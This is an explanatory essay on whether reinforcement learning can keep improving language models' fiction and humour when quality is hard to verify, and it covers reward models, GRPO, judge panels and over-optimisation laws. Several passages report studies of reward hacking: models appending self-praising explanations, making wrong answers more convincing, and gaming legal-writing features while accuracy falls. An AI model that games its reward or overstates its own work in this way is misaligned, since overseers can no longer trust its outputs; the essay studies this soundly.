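# Creative Writing and Humour in Language Models: Will Capability Keep Scaling Where Success Is Hard to Measure?

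## How language models learn from rewards, and what creative work lacks

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). People use language models to write stories, poems and jokes, as well as to solve equations and write software. A program can check whether the answer to an equation is right or whether software passes its tests, but not whether a story is good. Only human readers can judge that, and they disagree with one another. Models have improved fastest on work that a program can check, so it is an open question whether more computing power and training will improve their fiction and humour as much. The answer depends on how training works and at what point in it quality is judged.

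### From predicting text to earning rewards

Training begins with pretraining. Developers show the model an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Nobody has to judge the model's output at this stage, because the correct token is already in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than responding to it. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further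 training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

That further training is called post-training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the classic recipe, shortly before ChatGPT was released. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts. One of the paper's sample prompts is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Fine-tuning on examples is still next-token prediction, but on a small, carefully chosen set of texts, so the model learns to imitate them.

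Next, the contractors ranked different outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model on the rankings. This reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward. In the last step, the first model wrote new answers and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage the first model is called the policy, because it assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Since a reward model only approximates human judgement, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

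Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, keeps the loop but replaces the reward model with a rule. Lambert, who helped coin the term in 2024, gives the example of asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program tests the submitted function against known inputs and outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that the method's usefulness depends on having a verifiable truth to check against.

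Where there is none, developers need a substitute. One is the RLHF reward model. Another is a model judge, a general-purpose language model with a prompt that tells it to grade or compare outputs. Many developers also hand the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, explains their appeal for writing: quality there is either subjective or depends on several requirements at once, which a simple right-or-wrong match cannot separate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula. Each criterion carries a weight, positive for a merit and negative for a fault, and the judge answers yes or no to each. The reward is then

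(weights of the merits present + sizes of the weights of the faults absent) ÷ (sizes of all the weights).

Suppose a rubric for the bear story gives +3 for an ending that follows from earlier events, +1 for dialogue and −2 for spelling out the moral. A story with a fitting ending, no dialogue and a spelled-out moral scores 3/6, or 0.5. A story with lively dialogue, no stated moral and an ending that doesn't follow from earlier events also scores 0.5. The arithmetic is exact, but a reader could still dispute the choice of criteria, their weights and the judge's yes-or-no decision on each one.

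### One training step, with numbers

Most work on this subject uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. GRPO compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt, so it needs no separate estimate of a typical score.

In the earlier sum-of-primes example, the policy produces four answers: 77, 75, 87 and 77. The checker scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean score of 0.5 from each gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in the others. Nobody marks which lines of the working were sound. Over many prompts, ways of working that tend to end in correct answers become more common.

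*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends this simplified version. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. Here the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become +1, −1, −1 and +1. Liu and colleagues dropped the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

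How much a model learns from a group of answers depends on how many are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong scores, the original GRPO update is the contrast between right and wrong answers multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the number of answers and k the number of correct ones. With two correct answers out of four, the multiplier is 0.5, its maximum. With one, it is 0.43. With none or all four, it is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt because there is no contrast between answers. Using measured success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong.

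If the task is the bear and the seal instead of the sum, the policy writes four short stories, which need scores to replace the earlier 1, 0, 0, 1. A person could read all four, but a training run needs scores for many thousands of outputs, so in practice a reward model or a model judge supplies them. If a judge marks out of ten and returns 7, 7, 8 and 7, the mean is 7.25 and the advantages are −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 and −0.25. The original GRPO divides these by the standard deviation, giving −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58.

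Four answers to a sum, one right and three wrong, would give exactly those last four numbers. The division has erased the difference between being correct and receiving one extra mark, which the same judge might have given to another story on another run. Without the division, and with both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the story's lead would be a tenth of the correct answer's, but it would still go to whichever story the judge happened to favour. Slightly different marks for four equally good stories therefore change the model in a direction set by chance, whereas four equally good answers to a sum leave it unchanged.

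### Rare, noisy and biased rewards

Rewards for creative tasks may be rare, noisy or biased. These three problems have different causes and remedies, but people sometimes conflate them by calling creative tasks "reward-sparse".

Rewards for long mathematical proofs are rare because a proof-checking program accepts only complete proofs and rejects even one that fails at the last line. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about 99% of its groups of eight attempts contain no success. In the extreme case, Liu and colleagues point out, a model that never reaches a correct answer gets no reward signal, and reinforcement learning cannot improve it. But any proof that does earn a reward is correct, and developers can partly overcome the rarity by sampling more answers or choosing easier problems. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time needs groups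 of 69 answers to yield 95% of the learning signal that very large groups would give, while a problem it solves half the time needs groups of 11. Lambert reports that many teams train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

With a story, by contrast, a judge can score any draft at any time, however unfinished or bad. The reward is therefore not sparse, but it is unreliable in two ways.

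Noise is error that cancels out over many readings. For example, the same judge might give a story 7 one day and 8 the next, or one reader might be tired when another is not. Averaging reduces random error in proportion to the square root of the number of independent readings, so it takes a hundred readings to get a tenth of the error of a single one. Only some of the disagreement between readers is noise, however. If half of them like spare prose and half like ornate prose, averaging more readings gives a more precise score, but that score doesn't reflect either group's taste.

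Bias is a consistent gap between the measure and the goal, and repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. In *Writing-Zero*, an Alibaba study of reinforcement learning for creative writing, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score pairs of texts in both orders. The text that came first received the higher score about 60% of the time. Using both orders exposes this bias and largely corrects it. The researchers also observed a bias that is harder to correct. Models trained against ordinary reward models for creative writing often append long explanations of how perfectly the text meets the request, even when it does not. The reward model scores these explanations highly, and would keep doing so however often the scoring was repeated. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for whatever scores well. There is a good deal of theory on how far that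 search can go before quality falls.

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that matter: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree rather than just passed or failed. A formal proof has all but the last. A model judge can check stories quickly, many at a time, and rank them by degree, but people don't agree on what makes a story good, and the judge's score doesn't follow quality closely. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, asks whether a model can "practice" a task, which requires fresh starts, many attempts and a reward (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fiction easily allows fresh starts and many attempts.

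Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved them. This is weaker support than it looks because, as Wei also remarks, a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular, so the record consists largely of tasks that people picked because they could check them. It shows that models can be trained to do checkable tasks, but not how much more slowly they improve at other tasks or whether that improvement stops. The両 kinds of task also aren't cleanly divided. Jia and colleagues describe a range, with mathematics and code at one end, questions with loosely structured answers in the middle and creative writing at the far end. Even in creative writing, a program can check some features, such as the number of lines in a poem.

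### Comparisons and ratings

One way to deal with noisy scores is to use pairwise comparisons, which judge two pieces of writing against each other instead of scoring each alone. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. There is no correct answer and no obvious mark out of ten for either poem, but most readers could choose between them. *Writing-Zero* bases its training on such comparisons, on the grounds that they agree better with human opinion than single scores do. *Tournament Style RL* compares each new answer with a fixed set of reference answers and rewards it according to the share it beats.

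The standard way to turn many comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of item i beating item j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

If one goldfish poem has strength 3 and the other has strength 1, readers choose the stronger one 75% of the time. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the same rule gives the probability that readers choose text i over text j as P = 1/(1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))). The usual RLHF reward model is a language model that has learned to output r from pairs of texts in which a person chose one over the other. Its predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a story's score of 8.2 has no meaning by itself.

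The Elo rating, familiar from chess, is the same curve on a different scale:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the difference between two ratings. A model with a rating of 1,600 should beat one at 1,500 about 64% of the time, since 10^(−0.25) is roughly 0.56 and 1/1.56 is 0.64. A gap of 400 points means about 91%. The formula also runs backwards. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, the product of their recipe, to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 300 points.

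Such a rating depends on the pool of competitors. If every model in the pool improved equally, no rating would change. If new models keep beating old ones, the top rating rises, but it doesn't show how far the top model is from a good human author unless the pool also includes human stories. The rating also depends on the judge. Model judges and paying readers may rank the same ten systems differently, and both rankings will look equally precise.

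A single scale of quality can also hide a pattern in readers' disagreement. If one reader ranks three stories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three stories the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, although every pair splits two to one and no reader is indifferent.

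### What "keep scaling" means

The claim that models will keep improving at fiction and humour can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: larger models write better, more training computation makes a model write better, or each new release writes better than the last.

Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Different training outweighed a hundredfold difference in size. The labellers were judging responses to requests of all kinds, so the result mainly concerns following instructions rather than writing stories. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher has to compare models that share their data and training and differ only in their number of parameters.

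Training computation further divides into pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining doesn't require anyone to judge the model's output, so a model can keep learning from novels and joke books however badly the quality of its own writing is measured. Reinforcement learning depends on the reward throughout. For DeepSeek R1, the open model that made RLVR popular in 2025, Lambert puts the reinforcement-learning stage at 147,000 hours of GPU time, about 5% of the 2.8 million spent pretraining the underlying model. That share has since grown at the leading laboratories. The poorer the reward for fiction, the less this growing share of computation can be expected to improve the fiction a model writes.

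A new version of a model may differ from the last in its size, the books it was trained on, the reward it was trained against and the company's preferences about style, all at once. Lambert cites OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same. Preferring this year's stories to last year's can help someone choose a product, but finding out why they are better, and whether the same spending would work again, requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

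## Why an unreliable reward limits reinforcement learning and self-play: the theory

If human readers are too few and too slow to score a model's drafts, the model might practise against itself instead. This method, called self-play, has worked very well in board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, learned Go by playing against copies of itself and training on the results. As Reddy M and Karmakar point out in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), it reached superhuman skill without learning from any human games. Self-play relies on a reliable reward, such as the result of a Go game, and fiction has no equivalent.

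### Why self-play works in Go

The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, and anyone can apply them quickly and get the same result. Winning is also the whole aim of the game, so a strange-looking move that wins is a good move, whatever commentators think of it. Training can't raise the reward without making the program better at Go.

Self-play also provides an opponent of equal strength. A beginner who plays only masters loses every game and can't tell which moves were less bad. Similarly, a group of four wrong answers gives a model nothing to learn from under GRPO. Two copies of the same program each win about half their games, so there are always wins and losses to compare. As training makes the program stronger, its opponent becomes stronger too, and the rules still determine the winner accurately.

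Reddy M and Karmakar, like Wei, require checking to be accurate and use few resources. They also require that a model trained against a verifier can't learn to get false claims approved. They find verifiers that meet all these conditions only in formal settings such as game rules, proof checkers and program execution. They argue that human raters, reward models and model judges fail the last condition once a model optimises hard enough.

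### Two copies of a model write stories

Suppose two copies of a language model each write a story from the prompt about the bear and the seal, and one copy must also pick the winner. The opponents are still evenly matched, but no rule decides between them. If training rewards the judging copy for winning, it can win every time by choosing its own story, without improving its writing. Hiding which copy wrote each story makes this harder, but the same parameters still produce both stories and the verdict, so a model that hasn't learned to avoid an unearned ending may not have learned to mark one down either.

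The judge's small preferences then build up. If the judging copy slightly favours stories that end with an aphorism, those stories win more often, and both writers produce more of them. If the judge is frozen, the writers keep learning its quirks, and if it also trains on the winning stories, its preferences shift along with their style. In Go, bad habits eventually lose games, but nothing in this loop penalises them.

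In mathematics, researchers can use an answer key kept out of training to check whether a rising reward reflects better answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Qwen3 models by self-play on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with rewards from a model judge that had no reference answers. Suppressing the models' reasoning kept their accuracy low, but the judge's pass rate still rose from about 0.72 to 0.94 because their wrong answers had become more convincing. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. Stories have no answer key, so people could easily mistake a similar rise in a judge's pass rate for progress.

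Self-play between language models can also break down. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied a common arrangement in which one copy of a model proposes tasks and another solves them. A strict filter on the tasks admitted to training kept it stable under every reward tested, including one that rewarded the solver only for agreeing with itself. None of these rewards kept training stable without the filter. Developers could filter story prompts in the same way, but a model can train stably and still learn to write stories that no reader likes.

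Another form of self-play needs no judge. In SPIN, described in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a model trains against its previous version, and the method provably converges to the distribution of the training data. For fiction, that would mean writing like the human stories in the training set. That target is ambitious but fixed, whereas self-play in Go has no such limit. When a model judge supplies the reward, according to the survey, the judge's competence limits how far the model can improve.

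### More judges reduce noise but not bias

An obvious remedy is to use more judges. In a recorded talk, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy suggests a "council of LLM judges" for writing and expects it to give "something reasonable". Whether a council helps depends on why its members make mistakes.

Judges who are each only slightly better than chance can be accurate as a group if their mistakes are independent. If each judge picks the better of two stories 60% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time, a vote of 25 about 85%, and a vote of 101 about 98%.

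Now suppose that every judge picks the more ornate story, which is the better one in 60% of pairs. Each judge is still right 60% of the time. But all 25 vote the same way on every pair, so the panel is also right 60% of the time, and adding more judges like them would not improve it. Testing the judges one at a time would not reveal any difference between the two panels.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c, then averaging the scores of n judges reduces error only as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.2, 25 judges reduce error about as much as 4.3 independent ones, and no number of judges can do better than five independent ones. Language models learn from much the same internet text and often from one another's outputs, so they can easily make the same mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More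 Correct*, a panel of judges from three model families accepted an answer only when all the judges agreed, but it still passed 55% of the wrong answers that self-play had produced. Training directly against the panel did not help.

Bias also does more harm as training goes on, and testing the judges beforehand would miss this. The ornate-prose judges' 60% accuracy applies to the drafts the model wrote at the start. Once the model has learned to write ornately, both stories in every pair are ornate, and the judges reward the more ornate one. More ornament may now make a story worse, so judges whose taste hasn't changed could be right less than half the time.

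In an extreme case from law, *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded surface features of legal writing, such as citations, Latin terms and a formal structure. The reward rose steadily while accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072, far worse than guessing. The paper's subtitle describes this behaviour as "strategic abstention". Nobody would train a serious model on so crude a reward, but using a judge that overrates ornate prose to reward creative writing would be a milder version of the same mistake.

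### What noise costs

The cost of noise is easiest to calculate for best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n drafts and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. No parameters change, so the result depends only on the drafts and the judge. Reddy M and Karmakar assume that true quality and the judge's score both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them. The expected quality of the selected draft is then

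ρ × (the expected highest score among n drafts),

measured in standard deviations above the average draft. The proof is short. Split each draft's quality into a part that moves with the judge's score and a remainder that has nothing to do with it. Selection looks only at the score, so the remainder averages out to zero.

A perfect judge choosing the best of four drafts improves quality by 1.03 standard deviations on average. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality gains half as much and needs about 31 drafts to match the perfect judge's four. To match a perfect judge with a very large number of drafts, n, the weaker judge needs n raised to the power 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation, so here it needs n⁴. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that this formula greatly overestimates the number of drafts needed at practical sizes, giving 256 instead of 31 to match four. Outside the theoretical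 model, the gain was only loosely proportional to the correlation. Some language-model judges with a correlation of just 0.12 achieved 74% of a perfect judge's gain with 32 drafts, because they were good at picking out the top draft even though their scores fitted quality poorly overall. In every test, though, more faithful judges gained more quality from extra drafts.

In this model, noise slows improvement and makes it take more resources, but never reverses it. Quality declines only if the judge is systematically wrong. Reddy M and Karmakar produced such a decline with a judge that scored short computer programs by counting their symbols instead of running them. As the number of candidates grew, the true quality of the judge's choices peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing programs by running them reached 0.83. In a richer programming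 language, the quality of the symbol-counting judge's choices levelled off instead of falling, so a flawed judge doesn't always cause a decline.

### The over-optimisation law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the measured reward still rises while true quality falls. To plot it, the researchers measured the amount of optimisation using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point.

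The KL divergence compares a text's probability under the optimised model with its probability under the starting model. It is the natural logarithm of the first divided by the second, averaged over everything the optimised model writes. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a model stops producing the texts that made up nine-tenths of its output and keeps the rest in the same proportions, each remaining text becomes ten times as likely, and the divergence is the logarithm of 10, about 2.3. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

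Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward under best-of-n selection follows

R = d(a − bd).

The constant a sets how quickly quality rises at first, and b sets how quickly the judge's errors offset that gain. The reward peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), then falls. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, it peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. The table compares this illustrative case with one in which b is twice as large.

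| Drafts (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward, b = 0.1 | True reward, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 2.50 (peak) | 0 |

With the better judge, quality peaks at 200 billion drafts of a story, too many to generate in practice. Doubling b moves the peak to 1,400 drafts and halves the best obtainable quality. With four drafts, the two judges are almost indistinguishable, so a developer can learn little from a quick trial about how a judge will perform under heavy use.

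Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, R = d(a − b log d), and moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection ever would, because each update begins where the last one ended. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues tried the usual remedy, a penalty on the KL divergence. In their experiments it worked like stopping early, in that the model settled at a shorter distance but was no better than an unpenalised model at the same distance.

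They also found that larger reward models had a smaller b, and that the change was smooth enough to predict. Enlarging the policy barely changed the KL divergence at which the peak occurred. The larger policy started at a higher quality and gained less from optimisation. If fiction follows the same pattern, a larger policy trained with the same reward model would start with better stories but improve less through reinforcement learning.

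Because human labels were too expensive, the experiment used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices and served as the imperfect judges. The curves therefore show how long a small model's scores remain a good guide to a larger model's scores on ordinary instructions. They don't account for disagreement among human readers of fiction, because the gold model always gave a single, consistent verdict. Within that setting, the law did pass a strict test. The researchers chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

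### What researchers have found since

Later work has extended the law and shown it to be less universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted methods that adjust a model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Leaving out the reward model does not prevent overoptimization, because the preference data is also an imperfect measure of quality.

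Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Moving the model further than the data can support gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. They proved the result for a simplified model of preferences and then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained at least 97% of the variation, and it held when the labels were noisy.

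Because of the logarithm, adding data improves quality slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M from 9.2 to 18.4, which raises the attainable gain by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Even that assumes unbiased labels, because in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues the same model produced the labels and defined the truth. If the people who compare stories have a narrow taste, more comparisons bring a model closer to that taste.

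Developers can also keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, so that it learns to recognise new ways of exploiting it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Reddy M and Karmakar got a stronger effect with code. In their GRPO experiment, the true reward fell by 90% under a frozen reward model, but refitting the same model on a stream of tested outputs preserved about six times as much of the true reward. The fresh labels came from running the code, whereas labels for stories would have to come from readers.

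*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of reward hacking across optimisation methods, concludes that the evidence supports shared mechanisms of failure but not a single law, because the experiments use incompatible tasks and measures. That seems right. The formula gives good reason to expect a limit when a model trains against a fixed judge of fiction, but a developer can't use it to predict the training step at which the limit will arrive.

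### The generation-verification gap

The case for optimising a model against a judge despite these problems rests on the idea that judging is easier than writing. If a model can recognise a better story than it usually writes, its judgements can be used to train it to write better.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, turn this into a definition. Let Q be the quality of a story on a scale from 0 to 1. Let G be the average quality of a single story from the model, and V(N) the average quality of the story that the same model picks from N of its own attempts. The model has a generation-verification gap if, for some N,

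V(N) − G > 0.

For two drafts, they prove that the gap is the product of two quantities:

gap = (average difference in quality between two drafts) × (the judge's skill).

Skill here is the probability of choosing the better draft, minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. Suppose a model's two drafts have qualities of 0.4 and 0.6. Choosing between them at random gives an average quality of 0.5. A judge that picks the better one 70% of the time gives an average of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, which is 0.04 higher than random choice. The formula gives the same difference, 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04.

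Motwani and colleagues also prove that if each story's reward is its win rate against the model's other stories, a small enough training step raises average quality in proportion to this gap. Quality therefore improves only while the gap stays positive, which may stop being the case for several reasons. The stories may become nearly equal in quality, a risk because trained models are well documented to lose variety. The judge may be unable to detect the differences that remain. Or training may have filled the stories with features that mislead the judge, so that it picks the worse story more often than not and each step lowers quality.

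The definition does not specify what quality is. Motwani and colleagues set Q to a stronger model's rubric score in their experiments, so a positive gap shows that a small model's choices agree with the stronger model's. Their training experiments, which included human judges, test more directly whether the gap can be put to use.

### Why recognising a good story may be easier than writing one

The main argument is that a writer has to search for a good sequence of words among an astronomical number of possible ones, while a reader has only to assess the sequence on the page. Motwani and colleagues argue that creative work widens this gap in difficulty, because a story should be unlike existing stories as well as good, which rules out the easiest places to look. They compare the gap to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick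 to check is also quick to solve. Any checker can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates until one passes, but the search may take impossibly long.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) caution against treating all gaps between recognising and producing as the same. They separate factual gaps, such as recognising a name one can't recall, from computational and aesthetic ones. People can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it or write anything like it, and language models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own without being able to match them. They note that aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively, so their experiments deal with facts. Models taught invented facts could reliably confirm a fact before they could produce it, but with more training, generation usually caught up. If taste works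 the same way, which nobody has shown, further training would eventually remove a judge's advantage over the writer.

Checking a text can also be harder than writing it. Wei gives the example of an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write. The same is true of some properties of fiction. A model can produce an apparently original plot in seconds, but a judge can't confirm that it is original without knowing what other people have written. A judge also has to read and remember a whole novel to tell whether its ending makes use of a detail from the first chapter.

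Using a rubric adds a further problem, because someone has to write it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) observes that research showing verification is easier than generation compares producing a solution with checking it against a given standard. Writing the standard is itself a generation task. A judge may easily confirm that a story has a clear conflict and distinct characters, but it is much harder to decide which criteria separate a memorable story from a competent one.

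Finally, even when judging is easier, a judge of taste is less reliable than a formal checker. Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that selection with an approximate judge raises expected quality but never guarantees a correct output. The difference between judge and checker grows with the amount of search. Suppose one draft in a thousand is superb, and another one in a thousand is a showy imitation that the judge scores slightly higher. Among ten drafts, each kind has only about a 1% chance of appearing, so the judge mostly makes sensible choices between ordinary stories. Among ten thousand, there will be around ten of each, and an imitation will win almost every time. A proof checker given ten thousand attempts would accept the correct ones and reject the rest, however persuasive they looked.

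So selection can improve a model only as far as its judge can recognise better work. A weak writer with a fairly good judge may still improve a lot, and the over-optimisation curves do show real improvement at first. But the curves give no reason to expect the open-ended progress that the rules of Go made possible.

### The sceptical position

Andriy Burkov, who writes textbooks on machine learning, argued in April 2025 that making models larger no longer helped unless they also learned to reason through reinforcement learning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said reinforcement learning applies only to domains "where a reward can be assigned to the generation result", and listed mathematics, logic, code and factual questions that a model answers by searching. He advised businesses in other fields to build their own datasets, since he thought general models were no longer likely to overtake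 them.

A model judge can assign a reward to any story, so the argument fails if read literally. The over-optimisation results suggest a better version, which is that reinforcement learning helps only while the reward remains reliable as the model is optimised against it. Fiction may be especially hard because, as Andy Liu argues in *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?*, readers want different and often conflicting things, so there is no rubric common to everyone for a model to learn. Liu found it hard to judge a sample of metafiction from an OpenAI model, having read little metafiction and mostly disliked it, and he doubts that the average reader would do better. But he thinks models could plausibly learn to rate writing on specific dimensions, from which readers could choose the ones they care about.

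In *Verifiability*, Karpathy writes that progress on tasks that are hard to verify depends on what he calls the "neural net magic of generalization", or on imitation, which he considers weaker. But he has also offered an explanation for slow progress that doesn't involve the limits of judges. In an April 2026 comment reproduced by Willison (2026), he noted that laboratories put more people on code than on writing because code is worth more to business customers. In the Sequoia talk, he added that chess improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because somebody had added a large amount of chess data. Fiction might be improving slowly just because no laboratory has made a comparable effort.

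### The optimistic position

Optimists make two separate arguments. One is that judging is good enough. Motwani and colleagues argue this, as does Karpathy more loosely, who told the Sequoia audience that almost everything can be made verifiable "to some extent". On this account, the limits described above apply only to a fixed judge. A larger judge has a smaller b, and developers can change its criteria before a model learns to exploit them. As models grow, their judgement should improve along with their writing, which should keep raising the limit.

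The optimistic argument is weakest where it assumes that bigger models have better taste. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million comparisons from public forums. Larger models were steadily better at spotting deceptive answers, and the largest also improved on questions with well-defined answers, but performance on subjective preferences showed no trend with size. This weakens the assumption but doesn't disprove it. When people disagree, even a perfect judge can't match them all, and the small models may already have reached that limit. How accurately judges predict readers' choices in fiction has to be measured.

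The other argument is that models can improve at fiction without a judge of it, by transferring skills from tasks that can be verified. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that such skills already carry over substantially to tasks that nobody can verify. He also said that pretraining continued to bring gains, which contradicts Burkov. Amodei was "almost certain" of a reliable path to the unverifiable tasks, but his remaining doubt was about them, and one of his three examples was writing a novel. He offered no measurements of how much carries over to fiction.

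### What each position predicts

The sceptics' view implies that when a model trains against a judge of fiction, its scores will keep rising but readers in blind comparisons will soon stop preferring its newer stories. Larger panels would delay this only slightly, and larger judges would be no better at predicting readers' choices. Fiction would fall further behind mathematics and code with each generation of models, even at laboratories that worked hard on it.

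If a model's judgements are a good enough reward, readers should increasingly prefer the trained model's writing as training continues. The improvement should last longer when the judge is larger or developers update its criteria, and larger judges should agree with readers more often. If Amodei is right about generalisation, readers should prefer stories by a model given extra reinforcement learning only in mathematics and code to stories by the same model without that extra training.

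## Measurement studies: how well programs, rubrics and trained models predict what readers prefer

The sceptics and the optimists disagree about how well a judge can predict readers' taste. Researchers can measure this by testing how often a judge's predictions match choices that readers or editors have already made.

The largest such study is *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, CreativePreferences, holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from seven domains: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. The team divided it into 42 prediction tasks. They collected records of decisions people had made for their own reasons, rather than asking anyone for ratings. Some are gatekeepers' decisions, such as whether to publish a novel submitted to Amazon's Kindle Scout programme.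 Some are experts' selections, such as the annual Wigleaf Top 50 list of very short stories. The rest are community votes, such as upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt. The total of 317 million is less precise than it looks, because only about 16 million are individually recorded decisions and the rest are vote and engagement counts.

### Programs, written criteria and a trained model

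For each task, Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors, which correspond roughly to verifiable rewards, rubric rewards and an RLHF reward model.

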